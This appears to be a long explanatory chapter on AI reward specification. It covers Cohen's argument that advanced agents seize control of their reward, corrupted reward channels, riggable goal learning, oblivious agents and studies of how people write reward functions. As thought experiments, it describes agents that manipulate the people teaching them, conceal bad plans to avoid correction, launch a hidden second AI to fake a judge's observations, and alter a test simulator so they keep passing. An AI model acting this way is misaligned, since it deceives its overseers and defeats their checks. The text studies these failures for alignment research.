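The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its surroundings work at least as well as people do, and these include hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of an experiment against the value of what it would learn.
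3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to reach.
4. It can find a cheap way to test the rival hypotheses.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions open to it can probably do it. This includes taking lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as us, in any contest that it is possible to win.

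Some of these assumptions fail for agents that exist or that someone could build. A program that has only ever seen chessboards has little reason to suspect that it is on a planet where a computer records who won, because the idea that it gets rewards for winning at chess is much simpler. Asked about this case on Hear This Idea, Cohen agreed that such a program would not bother to experiment. He expects agents that do useful work in the world to be different, because they need detailed models of computers and cameras anyway.

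An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may find that no experiment is worth the reward it would give up, and one that has stopped learning can't learn from an experiment. Cohen has designed an agent that is too pessimistic to plan in the way the argument requires. Another of his designs works in a sealed room with its human operator, and he thinks theoretical arguments might show that it could not gain control of its reward. But he doubts that many developers will accept such restrictions unless they have this danger in mind. If they don't have it in mind, he gives a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously capable agent they build will happen to break at least one of the argument's assumptions. He intends his odds to be generous to optimists, but they are one person's judgements.

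Critics mostly attack the assumption about hypotheses. They doubt that advanced agents will try to maximise reward, since training may give an agent a different goal. A chess program could earn high rewards because its goal is to win at chess, without ever considering where the rewards come from. The agent that kept following the red expert while its rewards turned negative is a simple example of an agent pursuing something other than reward.

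Cohen replies with his own example. Suppose an agent gets 50 turns at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to spend its first few turns finding out what earns reward and the rest earning it. He argues that an agent this flexible is deliberately optimising reward, and that it would discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. The critics answer that people also learn new games this way, using the score as a clue to what counts as success, and that someone can study where a reward comes from while wanting something else.

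The video games can't settle this, because a high score in each of them is the same thing as success. The two kinds of agent would respond differently to the sheet of paper. An agent that wanted the score itself would be satisfied with a faked one, but an agent that used the score as a clue would treat the fake as a false clue.

The critics also point out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, the brain chemical often compared to a reward signal. Cohen answers that this would be evidence about reinforcement learners only if people acquired all their desires by reinforcement. He thinks many are innate, such as sexual attraction, which people feel before any experience could have rewarded it. His answer weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't show what a trained agent will want.

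Observing an agent investigate how a test scores it would not settle the dispute either, because the agent might value the score itself or might be trying to find out what the test required.

### Learning from rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how well an agent can do when some of the rewards it observes are wrong. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

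If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, no agent can do well in general. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent possible. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose that in one world baking cakes is worth 1 and standing in the shower is worth 0. In the mirror image these values are reversed, but the corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

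The researchers prove that an agent that uses its rewards only as evidence of the true ones can fail as badly as one that maximizes observed reward, even if only a few states are corrupt and good states are plentiful. They count the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as an approach to building such agents. After exploring, the agent settles on the state whose observed reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent sees there will reveal the mistake. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point at every step.

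The robot has this problem because it learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. Suppose it can also learn about the shower from the kitchen, perhaps by asking someone. Each room is worth either 0 or 1, and the robot knows that it gets false information in at most one of them. In both rooms, it learns that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. These values must be right, because otherwise the information would be false in both rooms. A robot that can observe only the room it is in would get the same two numbers, but it couldn't rule out that both rooms are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

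Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check every state either from a state it knows to be reliable or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. If three states could be corrupt, seven reports on each state are enough. At least four will be correct and so will agree, which means the agent can go with the majority.

In this result, knowing how rewards are produced protects the agent. It needs to know which states carry information about which others, and how many states could give wrong information. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when there is no corruption. The researchers think an agent could meet it by learning from stories, which people can tell almost anywhere about almost anything, or from careful human evaluations it receives back in the lab. Watching what people do is better than ordinary rewards but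 may not be enough, because it usually teaches an agent only about situations close to its own.

The theorem suits broken sensors better than mistaken people, because it assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. If Alice is mistaken about lava, she will be mistaken in both the kitchen and the lab, and the majority will be wrong. The proof also requires the agent to wander until it has visited every state, so the world can't contain a state the agent can't leave, which lava might be.

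Cohen also objects to asking people about situations other than the present one. Suppose someone has to judge a long series of actions that secretly launches a second AI, which then makes sure that everything the first one observes looks normal. The judge would see nothing wrong and give the series a good mark. In the theorem's terms, every state in which the agent had taken over the reporting would count as corrupt, and a capable agent might be able to reach far too many such states for a majority vote to work.

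Where second opinions aren't available, the researchers suggest having the agent collect many ways of getting a high reward and pick one at random. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and good states are common, this agent loses no more than about 0.06 points per step. The method works because the states with the highest readings are often corrupt, and the agent doesn't always choose them.

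### Learning processes that the learner can steer

The true reward in that model is fixed, however badly the agent observes it. An agent designed to adopt whatever goal its teachers give it may have more freedom to influence that goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how a very capable agent can respect the goals of a maker who is "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". A maker with the wrong ontology divides up the world in the wrong way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines two properties that limit manipulation.

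An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. An agent called Rob doesn't know whether its goal is to mow the lawn or weed the beds. Its designers have told it to ask a member of the family and adopt the answer as its goal. Rob will get 10 points for mowing if that is the goal, or 4 for weeding if that is the goal. Alice is equally likely to give either answer, so Rob will get 7 points on average if it asks her. Her son always says "mow", so Rob will get 10 if it asks him.

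Rob therefore asks the son, and would do so even if finding him meant it would lose 2 points whichever job it ended up with. The paper calls a learning process like this riggable, and points out that an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every possible goal to push its learning in the direction it prefers.

In an unriggable process, the agent cannot change, on average, which goal it will learn. The designers could achieve this here by making Rob ask only Alice. But Rob may still be able to manipulate her answer. Suppose half the days are wet. Alice wants Rob to mow on wet days, when mowing is difficult, and to weed on dry days, when the hard ground makes weeding difficult. If Rob can arrange the evening before for her answer to be reversed, it will get the easy job every time. The chance that it mows is still one half, so the process remains unriggable, but Rob now always does the opposite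 of what she wants.

The stronger property is that the agent can't influence the process at all. Rob's goal would then be to do whichever job Alice already wanted done, and anything people told it later would only be evidence about that. Her son's answer would be useless, because he would have said the same thing either way. Reversing Alice's answer would gain Rob nothing, because it would know that the answer was reversed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* likens this kind of learning to Bayesian updating.

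To do this, they have to settle a lot in advance. If the agent is supposed to learn by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". The paper mentions an algorithm that was meant to ask a user for a secret password. Its reward depended indirectly on the user entering the password correctly, so it had an incentive to tell the user the password. Most people would not call that asking, but a definition that required only a question followed by a correct answer would include it.

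### Keeping the agent ignorant

If knowing about the source of the goal is dangerous, engineers could try to withhold the knowledge. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes what he calls an oblivious agent. Its designers write a utility function but keep it hidden. The agent can submit a possible outcome and get back a score, which it uses to choose an action and then forgets. It can't inspect the function or erase its own memories, and it loses points for anything it comes to know about the function:

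total utility = hidden score − knowledge of the hidden function

The penalty is supposed to make the agent care how its designers react. If it does something they dislike, they will step in and explain what it did wrong, which will reveal something about the hidden function. The agent can avoid this by working out what they would approve of and doing that. Garcia argues that the method works for any hidden function, even one unrelated to what the designers want, and that it works better as agents become more intelligent.

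The claim about intelligence is doubtful, because an agent could also avoid correction by hiding what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan the designers would hate has a hidden score of 10, a plan they would like has a score of 6, and being corrected subtracts 100 from the score. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of concealing the bad plan, that plan's expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so the agent chooses the good one. If the chance is 99 per cent, the bad plan's expected score is 9, so the agent chooses it and deceives the designers.

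Garcia replies that a large enough penalty can always deter the agent unless it is certain to succeed, and that such certainty is very unlikely in a world the agent can only partly observe. But the designers have to choose the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at deception, and it will presumably get better as it becomes more intelligent.

Garcia also acknowledges that an agent with a poor model of people would probably do badly, since its good behaviour depends entirely on predicting what they would approve of. An agent might also find that the easiest way to avoid correction is to change what its designers want, and he has no complete answer to that. Nobody had tested the idea when he published it. He thought no existing agent understood people well enough for a test. He was also unsure whether the idea could apply to large language models, because these have no separate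 utility function for engineers to put in a black box.

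## How able the human authors must be

Every method of inference described so far relies on the authors having some ability. Rob can learn from Alice's formula only because she is more likely to write one that suits her than one that doesn't. Kosoy's PreDCA doesn't use such a formula, but it can infer its makers' goals only if what they achieve reflects those goals. Writing a goal takes several abilities, and a person can have one without the others, so no single number can express how able the authors must be.

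Alice has to choose well among the specifications she could write, predict what Rob will do with the one she picks, and foresee the situations Rob will meet. Her mistakes do little harm if Rob expects them, so it also matters whether Rob's author model can represent them. That depends as much on the engineers who wrote the model as on Alice.

### Choosing well among specifications

Suppose Rob considers three intentions equally likely: Alice wants Rob to avoid grass and doesn't care about lava, she wants Rob to avoid both, or she doesn't care about grass. She tests Rob in a garden without lava and chooses between the specifications "avoid grass" and "shortest path". The odds that she picks "avoid grass" are e^β to 1 if she minds grass and 1 to e^β if she doesn't.

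She picks "avoid grass". When β is 1, an author makes this choice 73 per cent of the time if she minds grass and 27 per cent of the time if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each of the first two intentions now has a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.73 + 0.27), or 0.42. The table gives the results for three levels of skill.

| β | Avoid grass, ignore lava | Avoid grass and lava | Ignore grass |
|---|---|---|---|
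| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

An author with a β of 3 picks the right formula about 95% of the time, which is enough to settle Rob's question about grass. But the table's two middle columns are equal in every row, so even a perfect author would leave Rob with a 50-50 guess about lava.

The author doesn't have to be skilled, provided that Rob knows how she errs. If β were −3, Alice would nearly always pick the formula that suited her worse. Rob would then take "avoid grass" as evidence that she doesn't mind grass and give that a probability of 0.91, the same as if a skilled author had written "shortest path". The worst author for Rob is one whose choices have nothing to do with what she wants. But Rob must know whether β is positive or negative, and theorems show that it can't learn this from behaviour alone.

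### Foreseeing what the agent will meet

Now compare only the first two intentions, which differ on lava. Suppose that an author who thinks of lava and minds it says so 95 per cent of the time, and that nobody else mentions it. Let f be the chance that Alice thought of lava. If she minds it, she stays silent with probability 1 − 0.95f. If she doesn't mind it, she is certain to stay silent. After hearing nothing, Rob should conclude:

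P(she minds lava | silence) = (1 − 0.95f) / (2 − 0.95f)

When f is 0, the answer is 0.50, so her silence is no evidence. The answer falls to 0.34 when f is 0.5, and to 0.13 when f is 0.9. The more foresight Rob thinks she has, the more it will infer from her not mentioning lava.

This is dangerous if Rob overrates Alice's foresight. Suppose a short cut across lava gains 1 point if Alice doesn't mind lava and loses 4 if she does. Rob will take the short cut if it thinks the chance that she minds is below 20 per cent, which happens when it puts f above about 0.79. If Alice never thought of lava but Rob believes f is 0.9, Rob crosses, expecting to gain 0.37 points. The chance that she minds is really one half, so Rob loses 1.5 points on average. If Rob makes the opposite mistake and assumes that Alice didn't think of lava when she probably did, it goes the long way round and misses an expected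 gain of 0.37 points. With these numbers, overrating her foresight loses about four times as many points as underrating it.

If Alice has written excellent formulas for lawns, they are evidence only of a high β. An engineer could easily make the worse mistake of concluding from them that she thinks of everything.

Foresight also takes more than imagining difficult situations. He and Dragan developed a method that searches for environments that expose flaws in a reward function. They compared it with picking the environments that scored as most difficult on a standard measure. Their method did better with a simulated designer, partly because it found environments that had scored as easy. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A careful author who listed every hazard she could imagine would probably not have included that road.

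### Is the author trying to teach?

An agent that draws conclusions from what its goal leaves out assumes its author would have told it what it needed to know. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether that assumption is safe. They study people who show a robot what to do rather than write it a goal, but their main theorem covers any situation in which the person and the robot want the same result.

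Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a target along the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. At first it thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking to the target will use it half the time, while someone who is teaching the robot will always use it, to show that it is allowed. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, it now thinks there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it is certain that grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong about many people who were just walking and happened to take the pavement.

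Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes the person is just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes the person is teaching. (Their literal robot still infers a goal, so it differs from an agent that reads its specification literally.) They prove that wrongly assuming someone isn't teaching works at least as well as wrongly assuming they are. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who is just doing the task, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as that person does, because a teacher is by definition someone who improves on ordinary behaviour. The literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the pedagogic robot with someone who is just doing the task.

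The theorem is slightly weaker than it sounds, because engineers can choose the robot but not the person. In an invented example, a teacher scores 100 with a pedagogic robot and 60 with a literal one, while an ordinary person scores 50 with a literal robot and 45 with a pedagogic one. These scores fit the theorem, but engineers who thought both kinds of people were equally common would do better to build the pedagogic robot. The theorem is a reason to build the literal robot only if the engineers care most about the worst case.

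The experimental evidence is stronger. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier study in which sixty people recruited online moved through small grids. The target was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours was worth either 0 or −2, so there were eight possible sets of scores. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would get a bonus for the points the learner then earned. Milli and Dragan had both robots guess the scores from the routes. As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant.

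People who try to teach evidently don't do it the way the teaching model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the gap, and the rest must come from other departures from the model, which the researchers did not identify.

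Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can produce worse inferences about their goals. In their example, three people have goal A and six have goal B. One person with goal A and two with goal B behave in the same ambiguous way, and everyone else makes their goal obvious. On an accurate model, a third of each group behaves ambiguously. The robot wrongly believes that the two goals are equally common, so with this model it gives each goal a 50 per cent chance for all three ambiguous people. With a less accurate model, on which two thirds of the people with goal B behave ambiguously, it guesses goal B with 67 per cent confidence, which is right for two of the three. The second model's error offsets the robot's mistake about how common the goals are. Engineers who correct one part of an author model but leave the prior (the assumed frequency of each goal)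 wrong may therefore make the whole inference worse.

### How experts write reward functions

Few studies observe people writing goals from scratch. In one, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent. Most were doctoral students, and all came from American research universities. Those whose agents did best won a bonus.

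The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had 200 steps and was meant to spend as few of them hungry as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote the goal as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct and very simple answer was to give a point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and nothing otherwise. Every learning algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

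The researchers counted a reward function as valid if an agent that planned well with it did as well at the real task as one that planned with the simple answer. 83 per cent of the participants had written functions that were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent had written ones that were valid when they were in opposite corners. This was even though the researchers had made the task easier for the last 18 participants by giving them a four-by-four grid, after seeing the first 12 struggle on a six-by-six grid.

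The main cause was a misunderstanding of how the agent would use the numbers. At some point in the session, 83 per cent of the participants reasoned about how good each state was by itself. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, −1 to being both, as the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. But a learning agent adds up its rewards over time, which only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned. It could collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, so the best plan under this formula was to keep drinking forever and never eat.

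Booth and colleagues regard the results as support for inverse reward design, because many of the formulas worked in some layouts and not in others, as we would expect if people write goals for the situations they have in mind. The study also shows that a single β would be misleading, because the same people writing the same formulas would count as fairly skilled in the easy layouts and no better than chance in the hard ones. If each participant had chosen between one valid and one invalid formula, as Alice did with grass, 25 valid formulas out of 30 in the easy layouts would correspond roughly to a β of about 1.6, and 14 out of 30 in the hard layouts to a β just below zero.

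Several people made the same sort of serious error because they shared a habit of judging states one at a time. The usual author model can't represent these mistakes because it assumes mistakes are independent. An agent that accounted for the habit could treat the four numbers as a ranking of states and ignore what they add up to. It would then avoid the trap at the water, but it might still conclude that the participant cared about thirst for its own sake.

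Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had passed over another that did much better with some standard learning algorithm. One participant wrote a function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. A reward function can reflect the quirks of the software its author used, so an agent trying to explain an odd number may need to know what that software was.

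Often nobody will have recorded how the goal was written. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars, and only one fully described its reward function and the accompanying settings. The researchers had to write to the other nine publications' authors. Eight sets of authors explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Each adjustment is a clue to what the author disliked about the previous version, but an agent that sees only the final formula doesn't have those clues.

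Booth and colleagues tested one small task and told participants exactly what the goal was. Alice has to work out what she wants as well as write it down, so her error rate may be higher than theirs. But an engineering team has more than an hour and can test its agent in more places.

### Authors who are wrong about the agent

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) focuses on false beliefs about the agent. In this account, an author starts with expectations, such as that the agent will reach one place and stay out of another. She then looks for a reward function that would lead to that behaviour if her beliefs about the agent and its surroundings were true. The function is misspecified if the agent could follow it perfectly and still violate an expectation.

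Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which an agent can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing further in either. The supervisor wants the safe state but believes the wrong switch leads to it, so any reward function she would accept makes the agent press that switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no "true" reward function for the agent to find. They think the agent should look for her expectations instead, since those don't depend on what she believes about the switches.

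The example depends on a detail of their definition, by which rewards attach to actions. The agent takes no actions in the final states, so the supervisor can score only the pressing of switches. If she could write "one point for ending up safe", the same formula would be correct both in her mistaken picture and in reality. An author who knows little about how the agent works does better to score results than methods. (Objectives that score only results have a different weakness, which becomes serious in very capable agents.)

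The switch example also shows that a supervisor's mistake makes her formula less informative only if Rob is unsure whether she made it. Suppose her formula favours the left switch. If Rob is sure that she knows which switch is which, it learns that she wants what is behind the left one. If it is sure that she has them reversed, it learns that she wants what is behind the right one, and presses that. If it thinks there is an even chance that she has them reversed, it learns nothing from the formula about which switch to press.

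Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that the agent knows exactly what the author believes about it. The agent works out which plans would be best under her formula in her picture of the world. If one of those plans passes through a state, she can't have wanted the agent to avoid it, or she would have rejected the formula. If one of them misses a state, she can't have required the agent to visit it. Every state that none of the plans would reach is possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them would reach is possibly required. The agent then looks for a plan in the real world that respects all these possible wishes. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states that prevent it.

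This method handles lava rather well. Alice believed that no plan would ever take Rob into lava, so Rob treats lava as possibly forbidden. It goes around the lava if it can and asks her if it can't. The method needs no prior about whether lava is bad, because it treats everything she didn't account for as something she might object to. However, this means Rob may ask about many harmless things.

In tests on five kinds of grid world, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and the largest grids took less than five minutes. For comparison, Mechergui and Sreedharan ran a simplified version of inverse reward design, which violated between one and six expectations on average in nearly every setting. That comparison is of limited use because the simplified version couldn't ask questions and left out the calculation of a posterior, which is central to the original. In the tests,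 a program that knew the right answers took the place of the human author. Real authors might answer incorrectly, and no agent will know exactly what they believe. The researchers also did not consider simple slips, such as a bug in the code for the reward function.

### Authors who know only that the goal is flawed

The human authors may know that something is probably wrong with their goal but not what it is. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong (2019) asks what an agent can do with only that information. The intended objective U can be written as V + W, where V is the proxy (the goal as written) and W is the difference between the two. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out and the agent's best estimate of U is V. The agent will then maximise the proxy just as it would if it had no doubts.

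People usually know slightly more than this. They expect to be worse off if an agent pushes the proxy to its limit than under some default, such as the agent doing nothing. Armstrong imagines a nail factory where the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent would make vast numbers of them and hardly any nails. The opposite error is possible in principle, but only if the owners wanted twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody does.

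An agent that learns that maximising is harmful can rule out every error that would make it beneficial. What remains must satisfy:

W(default) − W(maximum) > V(maximum) − V(default)

Suppose the default plan scores 2 on the proxy, and the proxy is accurate for that plan. For the plan with the highest proxy score, the proxy's error is equally likely to be −30, −12, −4, 4, 12 or 30. The table shows what three agents conclude, depending on how high a proxy score they can reach.

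| Highest proxy score the agent can reach | True value it expects before the warning | Errors that remain possible | True value it expects after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −4, −12, −30 | −10.3 |
| 12 | 12 | −12, −30 | −9 |
| 22 | 22 | −30 | −8 |

Every agent maximises before the warning and prefers the default, which is worth 2, afterwards. The strongest agent learns the most, because a high proxy score can be worse than the default only if the error is very large. It rules out five of the six errors and lowers its estimate by 30 points, while the weakest rules out three and lowers its estimate by about 15.

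Readers of Armstrong's post raised two difficulties in the comments, which suggest that the warning demands more of the human authors than it seems to. One is that the warning covers only the plan with the highest score. Suppose the strongest agent has another plan that scores 21, and the error there is unrelated to the error at the maximum. The agent has learned nothing about that plan, so it still expects 21 points and carries it out, probably with equally bad results. To prevent this, somebody has to tell the agent how errors at different plans are related. The other difficulty is that the agent needs a distribution over errors. An agent that knows only the proxy can't produce one, and an author who could write one would already know a good deal about the intended objective that the proxy leaves out. Armstrong says that the warning isn't enough to find a good objective and that the agent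 would need other information.

The warning also has to be true. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off. In one example, the true value of the world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, the proxy measures only happiness, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. An agent that maximises happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. The world's total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each. So an author who warns the agent that maximising is harmful is making a claim about how good things already are.

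Neth uses such cases to limit an earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, according to which maximising a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Here it is zero beauty, so people who start with little beauty can lose only a little.

### More capable agents and the same flawed goal

In Armstrong's example, a stronger agent makes better use of the warning. Without a warning, extra ability makes a flawed goal more dangerous, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* tries to calculate how much better the goal must then be. It considers objectives that score only outcomes and that the author sets before the agent learns about its surroundings. It assumes the agent can find the highest-scoring plan.

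The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the world so that almost nothing of value is left. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two, so only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

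The central theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that the author must build into the objective to stay above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ D / p

D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome from all the possible ones. The other quantity, p, depends on how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about a given outcome if it tries. This chance is averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest average for any outcome. The author has to divide by p because she doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each has a one in a thousand chance, she has to identify about a thousand safe outcomes before she can expect the agent to be able to reach one of them.

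How demanding this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, the corresponding figure for maximising an unrelated objective is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the author has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A team of engineers could supply that much. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the author might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, so the claim that no author could supply enough information depends on a judgement about how rare safe outcomes are.

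An imagined software agent for an electricity grid illustrates the kind of failure the theorem is about. Its objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because sensors trip a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger one. It also alters the simulator so that it keeps passing the tests. The engineers could easily have forbidden either step if they had thought of it, but the paper argues that they can't think of every such step, which makes this largely a problem of foresight.

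An agent can't avoid the theorem just by reasoning backwards from its objective. A formula alone can't give it more information about the author's wishes than the formula contains, so the same minimum applies if the agent settles on an improved objective and maximises that. The agent needs knowledge from somewhere else, and the theorem's assumptions exclude the most promising sources. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so an agent could know that Alice hates fire and have no idea how she feels about lava. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes together, but the groups are still independent of each other. The theorem also leaves out the gardens that Alice had in mind when she wrote the formula. An agent that knew a lot about people in general and about how its goal came to be written might need far less from the author,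 though the theorem can't be used to calculate how much less.

If the author can't improve the objective, engineers can limit how strongly the agent optimises it. The paper proves that however little information the author supplies, some combination of objective and limit gives better results than leaving the agent untrained. It calls this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already impose such limits when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. But the law establishes only that a suitable combination exists, and developers who set the limit too loosely would still have the original problem. A tight limit also prevents a capable agent from doing much of what it could.

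The paper also proposes updating the objective while the agent works. The human author could then react to what she sees, and the agent could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the paper leaves it to future research to establish when updating would prevent a catastrophe. Updating would certainly require less foresight from Alice. She would not have to think of lava before Rob left the workshop, but she would have to notice where Rob was heading in time to stop it.

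## Whether an author's mistakes can be told apart from their wishes

Suppose Alice's formula gives Rob 5 points for every step it takes in lava. A careful author who wanted a heatproof robot to explore lava might write this, and so might a careless one who meant to type minus 5. Rob estimates that one author in a thousand wants a robot in lava, and that such an author would write this formula nine times out of ten. If authors who hate lava get the sign wrong one time in a hundred, there is about an 8 per cent chance that Alice wants Rob in the lava. If they get it wrong one time in a hundred thousand, the chance is about 99 per cent.

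Rob can't determine the error rate from the formula. Rob could try to estimate it from formulas other people have written, but to count their mistakes, it would have to know what each of them wanted.

### Preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which expresses what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her good sense and biases. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. The researchers then suppose that an agent already knows her whole policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

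Whatever Alice does, any reward function could have produced her behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof needs only a planner that produces her actual behaviour regardless of which reward function it receives.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants money and is going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call therefore fits two opposite wishes, to win the hand and to lose it. The last three rows of the table give the kind of explanation that fits any behaviour.

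| What Alice wants | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Picks the best action, judging Bob's hand by the odds | Calls |
| Bob to win | Picks the best action, judging Bob's hand by his confidence | Calls |
| To call (1 point for calling, 0 for folding) | Picks the action with the most points | Calls |
| Not to call (−1 for calling, 0 for folding) | Picks the action with the fewest points | Calls |
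| Nothing | Calls whatever she wants | Calls |

Suppose we watch Alice play poker when she knows what Bob is holding, and she calls only with winning hands. She might want money and play well, or she might want to lose money and always pick the worst action for that purpose. To rule out the second explanation, we have to assume something about how people think.

An agent cannot rule out these silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits Alice's policy can be run to produce the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. Turning the policy into a silly pair takes only a few more lines, such as "give a point for whatever Alice does" and "pick the action with the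 most points", so the silly pairs are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also easy, so for every sensible account of Alice there is one of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.

The researchers also argue, but can't prove, that the sensible accounts are longer than the silly ones. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The silly accounts need no separate figures for this. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account, but they would first have to know which account that was. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't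 help pick out the sensible account either.

We might be able to tell a person's mistakes from their wishes by examining how they reach decisions internally. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she worked out her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when her chances were good or when they were bad. This would work only if the variables in her code meant what their names suggested. With a human brain, we would first have to find out what its states represent.

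### From poker to written goals

The first half of the theorem applies unchanged to written goals, because for any intention and any formula, we can describe an author who has that intention and writes that formula. Rob also has less information than the agent in the theorem, since that agent knows what Alice would do in every situation and Rob has only one thing she wrote.

The argument about simplicity is a problem for Rob, because an agent that looked for the simplest combination of author and intention would tend to settle on the literal reading, in which the author wants exactly what she wrote and never makes a mistake. This author is the counterpart of the player who wants to do whatever she does. Describing her requires nothing beyond the formula, whereas an Alice who forgot about lava needs a somewhat longer description. But with a single formula the difference in length may be small,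 and fairly weak background knowledge could outweigh it. The claim that sensible accounts are much longer is about all of a person's biases, so it doesn't carry over to one formula.

Inverse reward design is compatible with the theorem because it assumes in advance that authors tend to write formulas that serve them well. The theorem shows that an assumption of this sort is necessary and that Rob can't check it by collecting more evidence of the same kind. Alice's tests, revisions and typed comments are all actions, so they are part of her policy, and the agent in the theorem already knows both her policy and her surroundings perfectly. A record of the gardens she had in mind therefore helps only an agent that already assumes people forget what they haven't seen.

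### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

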